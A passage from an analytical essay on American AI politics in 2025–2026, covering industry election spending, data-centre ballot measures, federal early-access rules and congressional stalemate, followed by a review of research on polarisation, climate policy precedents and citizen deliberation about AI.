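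The result is poor evidence that money decides such races, because the network on Bores's side spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Voters also replaced one supporter of AI safety with another. Leading the Future could still call the result a success, since it had made an example of a legislator who regulated AI. The crowded primary drew more than $40 million of outside money, and nobody can tell from one result how many votes the AI advertisements changed.

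Candidates backed by industry money did badly in November's close races. In South Carolina's Senate race, a Leading the Future group and a pro-data-centre group spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. In Montana, a House candidate with $590,000 in support from Leading the Future also lost.

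However, Democrats did well across the country that day, and most Republicans backed by AI money lost, regardless of which network supported them. In Florida's 25th district, for example, Public First spent $857,000 supporting a Republican, who lost to a Democrat backed by about $260,000 from Leading the Future. AI may have contributed to the Democratic gains, but these results can't separate its effect from those of prices, the war or Trump.

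Success rates across all races are even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows why, using the record of the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which boasted of winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Such spending may be meant to earn gratitude from people who were going to win anyway, or to frighten others who are considering regulation, and election results would not show either effect.

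Culpepper attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, not to donations, so his account is consistent with the money achieving so little. AI companies could lose every race in which they buy advertising and still write much of the technical detail in the next law.

He also assumes that businesses broadly want the same thing. In AI, one group of companies funded candidates who would regulate the industry and another funded candidates who wouldn't, so almost any result can be described as a loss for business.

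### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had the most direct say over data centres. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that voters favoured restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures in 2026. Developers usually have an advantage over a town council because they bring lawyers, tax revenue and sometimes confidentiality agreements. A ballot measure removes much of that advantage, and the results followed public opinion closely.

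These places aren't a random sample. Opponents tend to put a measure on the ballot where they expect to win, and a town that welcomes its data centre has no reason to hold a vote. But selection probably explains only part of a result as lopsided as 46 out of 47. In an NBC News exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 76 per cent of voters opposed a new data centre in their community.

In the same exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, compared with the 35 per cent who told AP-NORC in October that AI was among the most important issues. Salience may have risen by much less than 21 points, because the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together and "major factor" is an easier answer to give.

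National politicians have begun to divide on data centres even though their voters mostly haven't. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, describes Newsweek's ratings of every member of Congress, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. On data centres, Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Unlike local measures, a national law can't pass without some agreement between these two groups.

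### Early access to new models

The strongest federal action on frontier models came from the White House, without a vote. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

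Few voters were following, since technology stayed below half a per cent of answers to Gallup's open-ended question that month. Yet PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was now reeling, with some members missing the regulation of the Biden years. Under quiet politics, we would expect a rule that suited the companies.

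Low public attention gave officials freedom in this case, and they used it against companies. Culpepper's argument depends on officials deferring to companies, and an administration worried about national security may not do so. It may also have been less willing to defer to Anthropic after their dispute over the Pentagon's contract, which makes the case a poor guide to how the government would treat a company it liked.

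Lawyers disagreed about the order itself. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. The export-control action a few days later supported Heath's concern, because a voluntary framework matters little if officials can force a withdrawal by other means.

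### Congress after September 2026

September 2026 should have been a good time to pass federal rules on AI, because attention to its dangers had surged. Within about a week, Solender reported several cross-party efforts. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposing parties, had a bill requiring a "kill switch" that a person could activate.

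The people who controlled the timetable were less interested. On 13 September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess. The next day Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". By 28 September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

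After Democrats won both chambers, debate turned to what the next Congress should do. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He proposed a select committee on AI and asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems by themselves (Hickenlooper, 2026). One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, developer liability and a joint committee of both parties (Giella, 2026). By the end of November, almost three months after the warnings, Congress had not passed a law on the risks they described.

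Lee's argument helps explain this, because Trump's post turned a vote for AI safety into something close to a vote against the president. Hickenlooper gave Republicans another reason for caution when he wrote that a committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Even so, Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found members divided on AI within their own parties, so a cross-party majority was still possible.

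An AI bill will still need support from both parties in the next Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 Senate votes to override him, including at least 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House.

Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an organisation that campaigns on AI policy, think secrecy contributed to the Senate's earlier failure, because the public never learned why it should press for a law. In 2023 the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine "AI Insight Forums" for senators behind closed doors. They led to a report that emphasised funding, and many of the bills under discussion stalled. Schumer himself blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

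The failure of the forums is weak evidence against the secret Congress theory, because the meetings were private but well publicised. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, and reporters waited outside. The senators were still in the public eye, and because the meetings were closed, they also lost the benefit of public pressure.

### Comparing the cases

The levels of attention in this table are rough judgements, since nobody measured attention to each decision in the same way:

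| Case | Public attention | Main interests | Vote or decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the House, May 2025 | Very low | AI companies and investors in favour | 215–214, within a budget bill | Passed |
| Moratorium in the Senate, July 2025 | Low among voters, high among organised groups | State officials and child safety groups against | 99–1 to remove it | States kept their powers |
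| California's frontier law, September 2025 | Moderate | Safety groups in favour, companies divided | Governor signed | Disclosure rules, milder than the bill he vetoed in 2024 |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Moderate | AI investors in favour, many states against | President acted alone | State laws remained but faced legal threats |
| New York's frontier law, December 2025 | Low | Safety groups in favour, much of the industry against | Governor signed an amended version | Disclosure rules with much lower fines |
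| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Low | Unions and consumer groups against | House Democrats rejected it within hours | No law by the end of November |
| Early access to models, June 2026 | Low | Government against AI companies | President and Commerce Department acted alone | Anthropic withdrew two models until 1 July |
| Bores's primary, June 2026 | High in the district | AI money on both sides | Bores lost | Another supporter of AI safety won |
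| Bills after the warnings, September 2026 | High in the news | Safety groups in favour, Trump and Johnson opposed | No vote before the election | No law by the end of November |
| South Carolina Senate race, November 2026 | High | AI and data-centre money for Graham | Andrews won, 51.1–46.7% | Industry's largest bet on a close race failed |
| Local data-centre measures, November 2026 | High | Residents against developers | Voters favoured limits in 46 of 47 | New restrictions |

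Quiet politics explains more of these cases, particularly the moratorium, the changes to New York's law and the votes on data centres. It fails most clearly to explain the June action against Anthropic. The secret Congress argument explains fewer cases, but it better explains what happened in September, when AI had public attention and there were plenty of cross-party bills, but no federal law passed.

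The two arguments are consistent if attention mainly helps people block legislation. A divided Congress offers many chances to stop a bill, and attention gives more people a reason to use them. Blocking pre-emption kept state laws in place, which suited a public that favours regulation, but Congress also blocked new safety rules that most voters say they want. Attention has led to new rules more easily where one party governs or voters decide directly.

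There is little sign of hasty lawmaking on AI so far. The most likely example of haste is the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which the government reversed in 19 days, but it followed no surge of public attention. September's electricity measure looks more like symbolic lawmaking. Haste may be more likely after a disaster, and none of these cases involved one.

Eleven cases can't settle the matter. They aren't independent, because four of them are rounds of the same fight over pre-emption and others involve the same companies. As attention rose, AI also became more capable, an election approached and Trump became less popular, so any of the other three changes could have caused what looks like an effect of attention. The selection probably understates quiet business victories. A company that gets a helpful definition into a regulation doesn't announce it, and if nobody notices, the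 case never appears in a table like this one. All the cases are American, and a parliamentary government with a reliable majority might turn attention into law much faster.

A better test would cover every AI bill in the 50 state legislatures, including the obscure ones. Researchers would measure local news coverage before each vote and compare the final text with what companies had asked for in their testimony. They could then check whether coverage changed the text, the chance of passage or both.

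### Popular decisions and good ones

A decision can follow public opinion and still be badly made. The votes on data centres gave residents a fair say, so people who live nearby will probably accept the results. But a measure that moves a data centre to the next county does not make the models run there any safer, and it may not lower anyone's electricity bill if both counties share a grid.

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to delete a clause from a budget bill kept states free to experiment with AI rules, which makes mistakes easier to find and correct. But senators deleted the clause overnight, without deciding which rules should be national. Companies reasonably complain about having to comply with many different laws, and the vote did nothing to resolve that.

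California's law came from a better process, though fewer people followed it. Newsom took expert advice after his veto, and the law requires a state agency to recommend updates every year as the technology changes. But the penalty is weak, since $1 million is trivial for a company that spends billions on computers. People who think catastrophe is likely will think the law does far too little, however careful the process was.

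The June framework could give officials better evidence than any other measure here, because they would see a model before the public does. But Conner reported in October that the government still hadn't published the framework, and that it was unclear which models it covered. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether officials have used it to stop a dangerous release or to punish a company they dislike.

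## Whether a less polarised public would decide better about AI

Claim 4 is that a less polarised public would make better decisions about AI. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but researchers have tested most of the steps in the argument for it on topics other than AI.

### The argument step by step

Tim Urban makes a broad version of the argument in Wait But Why's *The Big Picture*, the introduction to his 2023 book *What's Our Problem?*. He points out that technology now changes the world within a lifetime, whereas for most of history people could have jumped forward 250 years and hardly noticed a difference. More powerful technology increases both the benefits and the possible disasters, and he lists AI among the dangers. He also thinks American society is becoming more tribal and less trusting just as its mistakes become more harmful.

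Some writers on AI safety forums accept that regulating AI is political, since it involves controls on computer chips and legal liability for very rich companies. But they fear that if voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party will oppose it regardless of the evidence. They therefore want campaigners to keep quiet about unrelated subjects such as immigration and housing, because each extra opinion drives away some people who might have listened to them about AI.

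The two versions combine into one argument:

1. Polarised people judge evidence by which side it comes from, so large groups make the same mistakes.
2. Polarised parties block each other's laws.
3. Laws that do pass often change when another party takes power.
4. AI develops so fast that there is little time to correct mistakes.
5. A less polarised public would therefore make better decisions about AI.

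AI is clearly developing fast. California took more than a year and a half to go from its first frontier bill to a signed law, and companies released several generations of models in that time. But speed matters most for mistakes that can't be undone, and the government reversed its withdrawal of Anthropic's models within weeks.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that reducing polarisation would change how people judge evidence and how legislators behave. Closer agreement on issues might have these effects even if warmer feelings towards opponents did not, or the other way round.

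### The cost of shared errors

The average of many people's estimates can be accurate even if most of the individual estimates are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This works less well when people make the same errors. Suppose $n$ people make errors of the same typical size, and $r$ is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

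$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Imagine that 1,000 people estimate what percentage of office jobs AI will eliminate, and that each person is typically wrong by 20 percentage points:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of people | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.6 points |
| 0.01 | 91 | 2.1 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14.1 points |

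Even if the correlation between people's errors were only 0.1, asking a million people instead of a thousand would hardly help, because the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 10. If party leaders or a few news channels give millions of people the same mistaken belief, the size of the public does little to correct it.

However, two hostile parties usually make different errors. If their errors are opposite, the quality of the decision depends on how the country combines their views. Suppose the best safety rule for AI would have a strictness of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A party of 520 people wants 70, and a party of 480 people wants 30. The average is 50.8, which is almost right, but a majority vote between the two proposals produces a rule of 70. If 30 people then switch from the larger party to the smaller one before the next election, with nothing about AI having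 changed, the rule drops to 30.

Now suppose the parties all agree on 70. Polarisation has disappeared, but the rule is still wrong by 20 points and nobody is left to argue for a milder one. Less polarisation can therefore do harm if it gives everyone the same error. It helps if it makes people's errors smaller or more independent, or makes the parties more willing to compromise.

The arithmetic also applies only if there is a right answer. People who agree on every fact about AI may still disagree about how much risk to accept for faster medical research.

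### Do people judge evidence by its source?

Several well-known experiments suggest that people judge policies largely by which party supports them. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published studies in which American students read about a welfare policy that was either generous or strict. When he told them which party supported it, liberals favoured whichever version Democrats backed and conservatives whichever version Republicans backed. The content made little difference, and the students denied that the parties' positions had influenced them.

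Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested whether politics affects how people read numbers. They gave people a table of results that was easy to misread. Some were told it showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others were told it showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin cream table correctly. With the handgun table, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. A later study with a larger American sample found no sign that skill with numbers makes this bias worse, so education may do less harm here than Kahan's result suggested.

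The best evidence on the other side is a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand with 4,531 Americans on 24 policy issues. They showed people arguments and evidence, sometimes adding that the leader of their own party, Joe Biden or Donald Trump, took the opposite position. The leader's position often changed people's views more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people were told that the leader disagreed, so people seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information.

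This supports only part of the first premise. Party cues can lead millions of people to make the same error, but they don't seem to make people ignore evidence. If the problem is that each party's supporters rely on the same few sources, hearing about a danger from people they trust might help even if the parties remained just as hostile. This is consistent with the vaccine experiment described earlier, in which corrections worked when they came from leaders of the reader's own party.

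### Wikipedia's political opponents

People with opposing politics can also produce better work together than people who agree. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. They measured a team's polarisation by how widely its editors' scores varied, and used an algorithm to grade the quality of the articles.

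More polarised teams tended to have better articles on all three subjects. A one-point rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for politics and about 2 for social issues and science. One point is a large rise, equal to the difference between a team of identical editors and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and a rise of that size would increase the odds by about 12 per cent for politics and 3 per cent for the other subjects.

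The editors' discussions suggest why disagreement might help. Compared with the least polarised third of teams, the most polarised third debated a slightly narrower range of topics but used a more varied vocabulary. Polarised teams also argued at greater length, made fewer abusive comments and referred more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view. One editor admitted that an article about homosexuality was "in a better state" after an intense argument. But balance mattered, as editors who alone challenged a like-minded group were often banned.

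This is a correlation, and people who choose to edit alongside their opponents may be unusually patient. The political scores are also rough, since their correlation with party support was only 0.35 among 28 American editors who answered a survey. The pattern has some support from another language. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, treats political disagreement among Serbian editors as a strength.

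Wikipedia has only one article on each subject, so neither side can publish its own version and ignore the other. Editors must cite sources, and administrators can lock a page or ban someone. This process is closer to averaging the two sides' views than to letting the larger side win. An election doesn't require the winner to work with the other side, so a party with 51 per cent of the vote may be able to write an AI law without persuading anyone else. It may therefore be better to change how opponents make decisions about AI together than to try to make them less opposed.

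### What changes when people dislike each other less

If hostility causes bad political judgement, reducing it should improve that judgement. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) tested this in five experiments with Americans, reported in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* In four of them, participants played three rounds of a game involving money. Some believed that members of the other party had trusted them with a large share of the money, while others believed that those members had refused to share any.

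People whose opponents seemed to trust them felt much warmer towards the other party and more comfortable about mixing with its members. But their political judgements stayed about the same, including their estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths, their support for democratic rules and their loyalty to their own party's legislators. They were also no keener on legislators who worked with the other party.

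This is strong evidence that warmer feelings do not quickly improve judgement. But the experiments measured only immediate effects. Decades of hostility could still do harm, for example by changing which politicians win primaries or what news channels broadcast.

In 2024, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and dozens of co-authors reported the largest test of ways to reduce hostility, an experiment with 32,059 Americans, in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They collected 252 ideas from researchers and campaigners and chose 25 to test, all short enough for an online survey.

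The most effective of the 25 treatments was a video of about four minutes, made by a brewery. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, which retested the video, describes how, in it, pairs of strangers build a bar together and then learn that they disagree about a subject such as feminism or climate change. They can leave or discuss their disagreement over a beer, and all of them stay. The video reduced dislike of the other party by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. The average reduction across all the treatments was 5 points, about as much as dislike had grown in eight years.

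Other attitudes were harder to change. The last column shows how closely each treatment's effect on an attitude tracked its effect on dislike, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

| Attitude | Treatments that reduced it, out of 25 | Correlation with the effect on dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 23 | |
| Opposition to cooperation between the parties | 6 | 0.60 |
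| Support for undemocratic candidates | 6 | 0.56 |
| Biased judgement of political facts | 5 | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 | −0.02 |

The results for cooperation and political facts matter most for AI, and they are more encouraging than Broockman and colleagues' results. Treatments that reduced dislike more also tended to reduce bias more about facts, such as whether Biden lawfully won the 2020 election. But with only 25 treatments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. A treatment may also have changed dislike and bias separately, so the correlation doesn't prove that less dislike caused less bias.

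Three treatments that reduced people's dislike of the other party also made them more willing to support undemocratic practices by their own party. The benefits also faded. Two weeks later, about a third of the effect on dislike remained, and only 7 per cent of the effect on support for undemocratic practices. Voelkel and colleagues think lasting change would probably need repeated exposure, for example through social media feeds or politicians' language.

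The American results may not apply elsewhere. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies, in which a third of the participants had to think of at least three things that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties had in common. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, this made people warmer towards their opponents and improved some of their political attitudes. Across the nine countries, people who did the exercise were less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of their right to stand for election.

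In the United States, warmth rose by about 3 points, which could have been chance, and the other attitudes didn't clearly improve. In Italy, some of those attitudes got worse. The university also reports that people became more willing to compromise, but across all nine countries that change was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

None of these experiments asked about AI. A researcher could easily add the topic by showing half the participants the brewery video and then giving everyone the same evidence about a dangerous AI system, presented by either a Democrat or a Republican. The result would support the argument for depolarisation if the video made people more responsive to evidence from the other party, but would count against it if they only liked the messenger more.

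### What Congress still passes

The second premise, that polarised parties block each other's laws, is partly wrong about the United States. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee examined votes on every law that Congress passed from 1973 to 2016. Recent laws passed with nearly as much bipartisan support as those of the 1970s, and landmark laws typically had substantial support from both parties. Recent majority parties were no better at passing their programmes than the less united majorities of the 1980s and 1990s. When they succeeded, they usually had support from most of the other party's members in at least one chamber.

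Congress has also passed AI laws with support from both parties. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate had already passed it unanimously.

But Curry and Lee studied laws that passed, so their findings can miss the laws that polarisation prevented. A calm Congress might pass 60 laws, 50 of them with support from both parties, while a polarised one passes 30, 27 of them with such support. A larger share of the polarised Congress's laws would be bipartisan (90 per cent against 83), but it would have dealt with half as many problems. The political scientist Sarah Binder tried to measure this inaction by listing issues that newspaper editorials discussed and checking whether Congress acted on them. She found that deadlock had increased over several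 decades, and that in 2011 and 2012 it affected nearly three-quarters of the most prominent issues.

An AI law can therefore pass in a polarised Congress if neither party sees it as the other's victory. The Take It Down Act's supporters included sympathetic victims and large technology companies. Rules for frontier models would impose costs on some of those companies, and the president has already opposed such rules, so they are closer to the issues on which Binder found deadlock.

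### How climate change became partisan

People who want to keep AI out of party politics often point to climate change as a warning, because it did not begin as a partisan issue in the United States. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s just under half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans.

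Companies that would have lost money from limits on fossil fuels helped to create the split by funding lobbying groups and conservative think tanks that questioned the science. The proposed remedies also contributed, because taxes, regulation and international treaties were already unpopular with many Republicans. In a small experiment by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55 per cent of Republicans who had read about free-market solutions accepted a scientific forecast of warming, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about regulation.

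Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that news coverage of climate change increasingly featured Democratic politicians, and that Republican voters seemed to become more sceptical in response. The forum writers fear the same process for AI. A party can lose interest in a danger because its opponents keep talking about it, even if its own leaders say little.

The split had large effects on policy:

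| Measure | Who supported it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Bush and both parties in the Senate | Trump ordered a withdrawal in January 2026 |
| National cap on emissions, 2009 | House, 219–212, with eight Republicans in favour | The Senate never voted on it |
| Limits on power plants, 2015 | President Obama, without Congress | The Supreme Court suspended them in 2016, and the Trump administration repealed them in 2019 |
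| Paris Agreement, 2016 | President Obama, without a Senate vote | The country left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |
| Clean energy subsidies, 2022 | Senate, 51–50, with no Republicans in favour | Republicans cut many of them in 2025, also by 51–50 |

The 2025 cuts were in the same budget bill from which senators removed the ban on state AI laws. This history supports the premise that policy changes with elections, and it is especially relevant to AI because so much federal AI policy has also come from presidents acting alone. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and a Democratic successor could revoke Trump's orders just as quickly.

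In other countries, some climate policies have been reversed and others have lasted. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a new government abolished it two years later. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 passed with only a handful of votes against it, and governments of both main parties kept it. But in 2025 the Conservative leader promised to repeal it, so even a long-standing agreement between parties can end.

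### Did the stalemate matter?

The main objection to this precedent is that progress on climate change continued anyway. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, largely because German subsidies created demand and Chinese factories expanded production. Texas, which Republicans govern, generates more wind power than any other state. Congress repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar power with votes from both parties, and it also passed the clean energy research legislation that Slow Boring used as an example.

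The failed bill of 2009 set a target of cutting emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. The United States had roughly reached that level by 2021 without the law, mainly because power companies replaced coal with cheaper gas and then with wind and solar. But the bill also set a target of a 42 per cent cut by 2030, which the country is not close to meeting. The stalemate seems to have done little harm while cheap substitutes were available, and more once the easier cuts had been made.

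Even without new laws, public pressure also affected companies. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that ExxonMobil published reports on climate risk in 2018 after years of pressure from investors. According to the essay, much of this corporate activity may have been public relations, but the realistic alternative was no change at all. That is a fair point about reporting, but publishing a report does not reduce emissions.

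Making AI safer may not become profitable in the way that cutting emissions did when solar panels became cheap. A power company can cut emissions by buying the cheapest electricity, even if its managers don't believe in climate change. Some work on AI safety is also profitable, since customers will pay for a system that follows instructions reliably. But a company that delays a release to guard against an unlikely catastrophe bears a cost and may gain no customers. If the most important precautions are expensive, the law will probably have to require them, and a partisan stalemate would do more harm than it did on climate.

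Progress abroad may also help less with AI than with climate change. German subsidies made solar panels cheaper for Americans, but a foreign subsidy cannot make an American laboratory test its models. European regulation can have some influence because it applies to American companies that sell in Europe.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found, in surveys from 2023 to 2025, that Americans had a worse opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists, but that their views of AI scientists were less politicised. Although the parties have started to diverge on AI, researchers who warn about it can still get a hearing from both sides.

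### What agreement can hide

The argument for depolarisation also leaves out the benefits of conflict between parties. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association complained that the two parties were too alike to give voters a real choice. Something similar may be true of AI now, since about half of Americans told Pew that they agreed with neither party on it. If one party promised mandatory safety tests and the other promised to leave companies alone, voters could at least choose between them and know whom to blame afterwards.

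Parties that agree can also be wrong. In August 1964 the House voted 416 to 0, and the Senate 88 to 2, to let President Johnson use military force in Vietnam. They were responding partly to a reported attack on American ships that almost certainly never happened. The parties could make a similar mistake about AI if they both accepted that competition with China left no time for safety tests. An opposition party would then have no reason to question the evidence, although legislators within each party still could.

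Sometimes politicians avoid conflict by avoiding the subject. America's parties cooperated more in the mid-twentieth century than they do today, partly because both tolerated racial segregation in the South. The civil rights movement created conflict that forced them to deal with it. Trippenbach and colleagues include that movement among the campaigns that put their issues on the political agenda, and cite research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with changing a policy since 1945. A list of successes can't show how often such campaigns fail. The successes also include gun-rights campaigners, so conflict doesn't reliably favour the side with the better evidence. But a movement that avoids every dispute may get no law, or a weakened one like Idaho's law on risk scores for defendants.

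The forum writers reasonably answer that campaigners should fight hard over AI and stay out of everything else. Others on the same forums reply that safety researchers kept too far from the left, and that closer ties would have made them warier of the companies many of them joined. The choice depends partly on which allies a law needs. A campaign in California can succeed with Democrats alone, but a federal bill needs Republican votes, so seeming partisan would do more harm to a federal campaign.

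Urban also has an answer, because he doesn't ask people to be moderate or polite. He told Clearer Thinking that a movement could be "incredibly impassioned" without treating its opponents as evil. On abortion, he said he would feel closer to an opponent who argued in good faith than to an ally who tried to silence people. The experiments on polarisation don't test this version of the argument well, since they mostly measure how warmly people feel about the other party. Whether a voter likes or dislikes the other party may not determine whether they will consider its evidence about a dangerous AI system.

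## What happens when citizens deliberate about AI

Short treatments can make people like their political opponents more without making them better at judging evidence. Deliberation is structured discussion in which people hear evidence and opposing arguments before giving a judgement, so it directly addresses how they judge evidence. It takes hours or days, and organisers have held deliberations about AI in several countries.

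### How the two main formats work

A deliberative poll measures what people would think about a subject if they had time to study it:

1. Organisers survey a random sample of the public before anyone has seen any material.
2. Participants get a briefing with the best arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people who disagree with each other checks it for balance.
3. The organisers assign participants at random to small groups. Moderators make sure each group covers both sides, and keep their own opinions to themselves.
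4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views.
5. Participants answer the first survey again in private. Where possible, a control group that had no briefing or discussion also answers both surveys.

A citizens' assembly starts in a similar way, but its members try to agree on recommendations and usually vote on them. It tends to be smaller than a deliberative poll and to meet over several weekends. An assembly produces a text that a government can adopt. A deliberative poll is better for measuring changes of mind, because it has more participants and they don't have to agree with the group.

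Random invitations don't guarantee a random group. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, started with 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office and ended with 40 members for an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. Organisers can balance such a group by age and sex, but it still includes only people who were willing to join an assembly on AI.

### America in One Room

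The best-known evidence that deliberation reduces polarisation comes from a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared 526 registered voters who attended for a long weekend with a control group of 844. Participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 proposals, which covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, but not AI.

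On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans started far apart, with many people in each party at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend the parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26. These are some of the average ratings, where 0 means strongly opposed and 10 strongly in favour:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 to 2.4 | 7.1 to 4.7 | 3.8 to 2.3 |
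| Keep protection for immigrants brought to the country as children | 8.7 to 9.3 | 4.6 to 6.1 | 4.1 to 3.1 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 to 1.8 | 7.5 to 5.7 | 5.7 to 3.9 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 to 6.3 | 3.3 to 2.6 | 5.1 to 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 to 3.5 | 2.7 to 1.4 | 4.1 to 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 to 7.9 | 3.5 to 3.0 | 4.6 to 5.0 |

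Republicans moved most on immigration and Democrats moved most on expensive economic programmes, so participants didn't all simply move towards one party's platform over the weekend. The partisan gap on the Green New Deal grew slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

Affective polarisation also fell. On the 100-point thermometer, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. These rises are somewhat larger than the effect of the brewery video.

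People with the most extreme opinions seemed to change the most, but some of that change could occur without deliberation. Someone who starts at 10 on a ten-point scale can only stay put or move towards the middle, so a group of such people will nearly always look more moderate when asked again. Fishkin and colleagues therefore compared them with similar people in the control group, and the deliberators still moved significantly more on all 26 proposals.

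The control group stayed at home, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the briefing, the discussion and spending time with other participants. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all. Because Fishkin invented deliberative polling, replications by independent researchers would be useful.

Participants eventually went back to their old views, according to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site run by the Hoover Institution. But Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that deliberators still voted differently from the control group about a year later, and attributed this to greater political engagement. A weekend of deliberation may therefore increase people's attention to politics more than their agreement with each other.

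### Forums with AI companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has applied the same method to AI. In its first large exercise, held with Meta in 2023, participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. CDDRL's *Science and Technology* puts their number at 1,545. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't had more similar views afterwards.

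Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum on AI agents that the lab ran in November 2025 with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, talked in small groups on an online platform. Academics and non-profits checked the briefing. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those when there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

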